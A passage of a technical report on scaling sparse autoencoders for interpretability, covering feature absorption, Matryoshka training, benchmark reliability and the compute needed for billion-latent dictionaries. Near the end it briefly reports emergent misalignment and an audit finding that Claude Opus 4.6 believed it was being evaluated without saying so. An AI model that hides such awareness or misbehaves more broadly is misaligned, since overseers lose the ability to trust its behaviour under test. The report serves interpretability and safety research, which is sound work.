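Width makes absorption worse because a narrow dictionary may have no latent for "short" that could absorb the general feature. Among the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, absorption was more common in the wider ones and in those with fewer active latents. *SAEBench* trained dictionaries of every width on the same 500 million tokens, so its wider ones may have been further from convergence. This is unlikely to be the main cause of their higher absorption, since Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data did not systematically reduce it.

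Some of the improvement with width in the scaling laws may come from absorption, which makes latents less reliable. With k fixed, each latent that absorption switches off allows another to be active, which can lower the reconstruction error.

### How Matryoshka training reduces absorption

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents in which the first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 6,144, and so on through five nested sizes. If a "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and a "short" latent comes later, the smallest dictionary's error rises when the "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short", because that dictionary has no "short" latent to compensate. Latents in the same group can still absorb one another, so the method only reduces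 the incentive for absorption.

At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. On average, a Matryoshka dictionary needed one latent to represent a first letter, and a BatchTopK dictionary needed three. As the width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka's scores improved or stayed stable on almost every measure, while other types' scores often fell.

Matryoshka had slightly higher reconstruction error than BatchTopK, explaining 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. If error falls with width at the rates measured for TopK on the same layer, an ordinary dictionary with roughly 40,000 latents would match the error of a Matryoshka dictionary with 65,536. Choosing by reconstruction error alone would therefore favor BatchTopK, which had ten times as much absorption.

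### How reliable the benchmarks are

Declining SCR and TPP scores are weaker evidence against wide dictionaries than absorption is. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested whether SCR, TPP and four other measures track dictionary quality. Both scores fell during training when the test removed 500 latents, as though training made the dictionaries worse. SCR also fell during training for two BatchTopK dictionaries when the test removed only 10 latents.

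A fall in SCR scores during training could partly reflect a real decline in the dictionary's quality, since absorption can also grow with training. But on artificial data with known features, better dictionaries tended to get lower SCR scores when many latents were removed. That experiment used a single width, so it doesn't show whether SCR ranks dictionaries of different widths correctly.

Benchmark scores also vary by chance. Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed. With 50 latents removed, TPP scores had a standard deviation of 23% of their mean. When each dictionary has only one run, a difference of less than about 0.035 in one-latent probing accuracy could be noise. A newer version of the probing test, with 113 datasets instead of five, can detect differences as small as about 0.004 and was the most reliable measure.

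### Probing scores that do not change with width

The newer probing test also provides the clearest example of usefulness staying flat as width grows. The example comes from *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, an undated web report from the interpretability company Goodfire, signed only with the username chanind-goodfire. It covers twelve BatchTopK dictionaries for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with k = 100, trained on 114 million to 909 million tokens. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

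| Width | Average score over four token budgets | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.785 | 0.784–0.786 |
| 131,072 | 0.786 | 0.778–0.792 |
| 524,288 | 0.778 | 0.775–0.781 |

A classifier on the original activations scored 0.926, so the dictionaries had plenty of room to improve. However, the comparison could not detect differences smaller than 0.028, about a fifth of the gap between these dictionaries and the original activations, so it could have missed a modest gain or loss from width. The report's purpose was to test arithmetic that takes less compute, and all twelve runs stored part of the optimizer's data at 8-bit precision. In separate comparisons at 32,768 latents, this storage had no detectable effect on probing for the same type of dictionary.

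The choice of concepts may matter more. Probing tasks mostly use common concepts, because researchers need thousands of labeled examples. A concept that occurs once in 10,000 tokens has an even chance of having its own latent in a dictionary with only about 10,000 alive latents, according to the frequency threshold from the Claude 3 Sonnet census. Adding half a million latents for rarer concepts would not help with such tasks, so a wide dictionary could be much better for studying rare concepts even if probing scores don't improve with width.

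chanind-goodfire also measured how well the same twelve dictionaries reconstructed the unusually large activations at the start of a text, which were excluded from training. The error on these activations was 8 to 147 times each dictionary's error on ordinary tokens at 32,768 latents, and 270 to 5,508 times at 524,288. Low precision accounts for part of this, but at full precision the ratio still rose from 2.8 to 17 when the width grew from 32,768 to 131,072. Wider dictionaries may therefore be less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, even when their average error is lower.

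### Agreement between runs as width grows

Paulo and Belrose found that separate runs of TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M agreed less as the dictionaries became wider, though one might expect more agreement if dictionaries recovered a fixed set of features. Agreement also fell as k grew. ReLU and Gated dictionaries on GPT-2 agreed more across runs than TopK ones.

Letting several latents share a counterpart gave almost the same agreement, so the one-to-one matching doesn't explain why agreement is low. Training length may partly explain why agreement falls as width increases. Dictionaries of every width were trained on 8 billion tokens, and agreement improved with longer training, so the widest dictionaries may have been furthest from convergence. Nobody has repeated the comparison with each width trained to convergence. Absorption is probably not the main cause, because raising k reduces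 absorption but also lowers agreement.

Latents that appear in only one run can still be meaningful. Latents shared by more runs had better explanations on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of longer words. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that the same latents recur.

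### When a lower error means a better dictionary

Reconstruction error is a reasonable proxy for usefulness when comparing dictionaries of one type with the same k. It predicts the effect on the subject model's loss, and in Gao's experiments probing, explanations and ablation sparsity generally improved as it fell. It is also far more precise than the alternatives, and Chanin found that no other measure separated dictionaries as clearly as squared error. The benchmarks ranked very different dictionaries in broadly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was only 0.08 for four similar Matryoshka dictionaries. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor way to choose between close variants.

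Reconstruction error, however precise, isn't relevant to every task. It doesn't reliably show which type of dictionary is more useful, since Matryoshka dictionaries had the best scores on five of the eight *SAEBench* measures despite their higher error. Even within one type, it is a poor guide to choosing a width. Someone who needs a latent that detects every instance of a general concept may be better off with a narrower dictionary or a Matryoshka one, while someone looking for a latent for a rare chemical element needs a dictionary with many latents. For common concepts, several widths may work equally well, and the narrowest of them then takes the least compute to train and the least effort to inspect.

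## Extrapolating the laws to frontier models

The frequency threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that a dictionary needs about a billion alive latents to represent concepts that appear once in a billion tokens. No published law was fitted to dictionaries near that width. Extrapolating the laws that far gives a rough idea of how much compute is required and which assumptions matter most.

### The largest dictionaries with published sizes

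The two best-known large dictionaries date from 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million latents on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens to train one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Excluding dead latents, the first has about 12 million and the second about 15.6 million.

Later dictionaries with published sizes are not necessarily wider. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a TopK dictionary that OpenAI trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o, with k = 64 and 2.1 million latents, an eighth as many as in OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary. Anthropic may have trained wider dictionaries. Blockchain.News' *Largest Sparse Autoencoders Trained on Thousands of Chips* (2026) relays a post in which Chris Olah mentions the largest sparse autoencoders to date. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published their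 width, and the article connects them with *Scaling Monosemanticity*, so the post may partly describe that 2024 work.

Both 2024 teams used trends from smaller runs to choose settings for the large ones. Templeton's team tried several learning rates close to the predicted one and kept the one with the lowest loss.

Some problems don't show up in small runs. At large scale, the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues used to reduce dead latents occasionally produced invalid numbers. They set the loss to zero each time this happened, because it would otherwise have ruined the run. They also had to split the 16-million-latent dictionary into 512 parts. At that size, a straightforward implementation could be ten times slower than their optimized one.

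### A billion latents at one site

The figures below are for a hypothetical TopK dictionary with a billion latents and k = 32, trained on the GPT-4 layer that Gao and colleagues studied. They are only illustrations, because this dictionary would be about 60 times as wide as the largest one trained on that layer.

At k = 32, the joint law is approximately

L(n) = 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.199

The scaling law predicts a normalized MSE of 0.100 + 0.199 ≈ 0.30 at 16.8 million latents and 0.051 + 0.199 ≈ 0.25 at a billion. The removable error, the first term in each sum, nearly halves, but the total falls by only 16%. Raising k to 128 at 16.8 million latents would lower the predicted error to 0.23, less than at a billion latents, with little extra compute.

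The compute depends on how the number of training tokens grows with width. The table compares two rules for this growth, both starting from the 40 billion tokens of the GPT-4 run. The operation counts assume d = 10,000 because GPT-4's activation dimension isn't public. For comparison, the last row shows a hypothetical language model of the same dimension, with 100 layers and about 120 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens.

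| | 16.8 million latents | 1 billion, tokens growing as n^0.65 | 1 billion, tokens growing as n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 40 billion | 570 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Compute relative to the GPT-4 dictionary | 1 | 850 | 3,550 |
| Operations (12ndT) | 8.1 × 10²² | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Share of the invented model's pretraining compute | 1.1% | 9.5 times | 40 times |

Code that skips the multiplications by zero could reduce the figures in the last two rows by up to a factor of six. Training the billion-latent dictionary on a single layer would still take at least 1.6 times as much compute as pretraining the hypothetical model. If the model were trained on 100 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, all the shares would be a tenth as large.

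Both token budgets are probably too low. The predicted error of 0.25 assumes training to convergence, and the 16-million-latent dictionary had not converged after 40 billion tokens. The smaller budget may also be too small for rare concepts. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about 570 times in it and 2,400 times in the larger one. In the data sweeps on Llama-3.1 8B, dictionaries needed about 1,250 unique activations per latent, which would correspond to about 1,250 appearances.

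Memory is another constraint. With d = 10,000, the dictionary has 20 trillion weights, which take 40 terabytes to store at two bytes each. Training takes several times as much memory, because the optimizer keeps additional numbers for every weight. If each part held as many latents as in Gao's largest run, the dictionary would need about 30,500 parts, compared with 512 in that run.

Gao's compute law, fitted up to about C = 10⁻⁵, can also be extrapolated to C = 1, where one dictionary for one layer takes as much compute as pretraining GPT-4 did. It predicts 0.09 + 0.056 ≈ 0.146.

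That is below the joint law's floor for k = 32, so the two laws disagree. The value at C = 1 is extrapolated across a factor of 100,000 in compute, so it is best read as a sign that even an enormous budget would leave a noticeable error.

### What could break the forecast

The width exponent comes from one layer of one model. Exponents in the Gemma 2 models vary considerably between layers, and Gao and colleagues found worse exponents for larger subject models at fixed k. With an exponent of 0.10 instead of 0.163, going from 16.8 million latents to a billion would lower the removable error by 34% instead of 49%. A larger subject model would probably also start from a higher error, so it would need more than a billion latents to reach 0.25.

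Dead latents would raise the error only slightly but waste much of the compute. If 65% of the billion latents were dead and only the others counted towards width, the predicted error would rise from 0.25 to 0.26. Nearly two thirds of the compute would go to latents that never fire, and the dictionary would have only 350 million latents to represent concepts.

Dead latents would also be harder to identify. With k = 32 and a billion latents, the average latent fires once in 31 million tokens, so the usual test on 10 million tokens would count most of a healthy dictionary as dead. Gao and colleagues use the same test during training to decide which latents the auxiliary loss should act on. They note that this sets a rough minimum rate of one firing per 10 million tokens, although some latents may fire less often because the auxiliary loss has a small weight. A billion-latent run would need a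 much longer test period, and nobody has published a test of the recipe under those conditions.

Uncertainty about the floor matters less for this forecast than for longer extrapolations. A plain power law that matches the joint law at 131,072 and 16.8 million latents predicts an error of 0.22 at a billion latents, while the joint law, which has a floor, predicts 0.25. At a trillion latents, the predictions are 0.14 and 0.22. A billion-latent run might not settle whether the floor is real, because differences in training could also produce a gap of 0.03.

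Current models also process text that is very different from the data used to fit the law. Gao and colleagues warned that their 64-token contexts might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behavior. The GPT-4o dictionary used contexts of 1,024 tokens. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026), about collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, notes that frontier models reason over many steps and call tools. Later tokens in a context are harder to reconstruct, so the error on such a long session could be well above 0.25.

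Finally, the forecast covers a single site. Dictionaries for one site in each of the hypothetical model's 100 layers would take 100 times the compute, and covering three sites in every layer, as He and colleagues did, would take roughly 300 times the compute.

The errors would also add up across layers. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time typically made a language model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Gao's largest dictionary did slightly better, at 10% of the compute. Bushnaq added that studying how latents in different layers interact requires inserting several dictionaries at once, which could reduce performance further. A reconstruction error that is tolerable at one layer may therefore be too high when dictionaries replace the activations at every layer.

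### What could lower the cost

Routing is the most direct way to reduce the number of operations. Templeton and Gao suggested combining dictionaries with mixture-of-experts methods. Mudide and colleagues did this with Switch dictionaries, which often matched TopK's error with about a tenth of the compute. If that reduction held at a billion latents, the run would take 85 to 355 times the compute of the GPT-4 dictionary instead of 850 to 3,550 times.

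Switch dictionaries call for caution because the experiments on them were thousands of times smaller, and because they need more latents than TopK dictionaries for the same error, which would mean storing more than 20 trillion weights. Code that exploits sparsity wouldn't lower the multiples of 850 and 3,550, because Gao's team already used it for the GPT-4 run.

Reusing activations saves a much smaller share of compute for a billion-latent dictionary than for a small one. Producing one activation from the middle layer of the hypothetical model takes about 1.2 × 10¹¹ operations, while training a billion latents on it takes 1.2 × 10¹⁴ without code that exploits sparsity. Reuse could therefore reduce total compute by at most about 0.1%, or less than 1% with such code.

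Reuse could still save storage, since 2.4 trillion activations of this size would take about 48 petabytes. The saving depends on how the number of unique activations needed grows with width:

- If it grows in proportion to width, a billion latents need about 1.25 trillion unique activations. That is more than the entire smaller budget and about half of the larger one, which leaves room for at most two passes.
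- If it grows with the square root of width, 8 to 15 billion could be enough, and training could replay them dozens of times.

At a billion latents, the repetition formula that Koriagin and colleagues fitted predicts that all repeats of an activation together would be worth only about 7% of its first presentation. This is far outside the fitted range, so the exact number is unreliable, but the formula gives little support for heavy replay at this scale.

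Cheaper hardware would lower the price without changing the number of operations. If the price of an operation halved every two years, the 850-fold increase would take about 19 years to offset and the 3,550-fold increase about 24. A laboratory can also spend more than OpenAI did on its 2024 dictionary. But cheaper hardware also makes larger subject models affordable, so it does little to reduce a dictionary's cost relative to that of the newest model.

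Using data more efficiently could also help. Templeton and colleagues suggested attribution SAEs, whose training would use gradients to account for how much each part of an activation affects the model's output. They hoped this would let a dictionary learn rare features from fewer examples. For a billion latents, halving the number of examples needed per latent would also halve the training compute.

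The largest reductions in training come from limiting what a dictionary covers. After training on only about 50 million tokens, for example, the medical dictionaries for Gemma 2 explained more variance in medical text than general dictionaries did.

### Whether a complete dictionary is affordable

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, even in the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of the total number, and weren't sure it was right to think in terms of "all the features". They argued that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the model itself. They called this untenable and concluded that the field needed significantly more efficient algorithms.

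Under its assumptions, the calculation above supports their view. Training billion-latent dictionaries for all 100 layers of the invented model would take 950 to 4,000 times its pretraining compute, or about 160 to 660 times with sparse code. Even dictionaries the size of Gao's largest would take about 1.1 times its pretraining compute, or 0.2 times with sparse code. So a full set at the 2024 scale would take a lot of compute but looks feasible, while a full set at a billion latents looks infeasible.

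Whether the problem gets worse as models grow is less clear. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat it as an open question whether the cost of dictionaries grows faster or slower than the cost of the models they explain. A simple formula shows what the answer depends on. Training dictionaries of width n at all L layers on T tokens takes 12ndTL operations. Pretraining a dense transformer with 12Ld² weights on D tokens takes 72Ld²D. The ratio is

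relative cost = (n / 6d) × (T / D)

The number of layers cancels out. If models keep the same proportions as they grow, d increases as the cube root of the number of weights. With T/D constant, dictionaries therefore need more compute relative to the model if the width they need grows faster than the cube root of model size. If the number of features grew in proportion to the number of weights, this ratio would be about 4.6 times as high for a model ten times as large. If the width needed grew only in proportion to d, the ratio would stay the same.

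Gao's comparison of subject models could help show how fast the required width grows with model size, but outsiders can't calculate the rate without knowing the model sizes. The rate also depends on the goal, since the width needed to reach a fixed reconstruction error could grow slowly while the number of rare features grows quickly.

These costs are the main argument for partial dictionaries. Sharkey and colleagues note that dictionaries trained on data for a particular task preserve more of the subject model's performance. Even a general dictionary can be useful without being close to complete. OpenAI researchers used their GPT-4o dictionary, which is far from complete, to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad answers in a narrow area makes it behave badly more generally.

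Templeton and colleagues give two reasons to prefer a broad dictionary. It only has to be trained once to produce millions of latents, and finding the relevant ones afterwards often takes only a few prompts. It can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, which matters for safety because researchers may not know in advance what kind of problem a model has. A specialized dictionary works well for investigating a known problem, but someone has to choose its subject first, so it is unlikely to reveal problems nobody suspected.

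Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from complete explanation as its main goal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared this goal to a precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, writes that the team historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the year before the update, the team turned to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

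Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what safety work needs now. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may reveal less, and researchers need to investigate why Claude and other systems have recently misbehaved. Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. So the change of priorities is some evidence that complete decomposition is a poor use of effort for the next year or two. But it isn't an estimate of the resources a complete dictionary would require, and one could still be worth having.

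Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes their move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems directly and measuring progress with experiments.

One newer method avoids the choice of width. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both start as copies of the subject model, so the system's size depends on the size of that model instead of the number of concepts it represents. A rare concept doesn't need its own latent if the describing model can put it into words. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the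 model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. However, the descriptions are harder to compare than activation values, and training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, of Goodfire, questions whether researchers need dictionaries at all, arguing that the field misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. In the last layer of the vision network InceptionV1, almost no neurons were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If this holds for language models, researchers could study the subject model's own neurons, whose number is fixed, instead of training a billion latents. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis, and it concerns individual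 neurons, whereas most of the scaling laws describe the residual stream, where the outputs of many neurons are added together.
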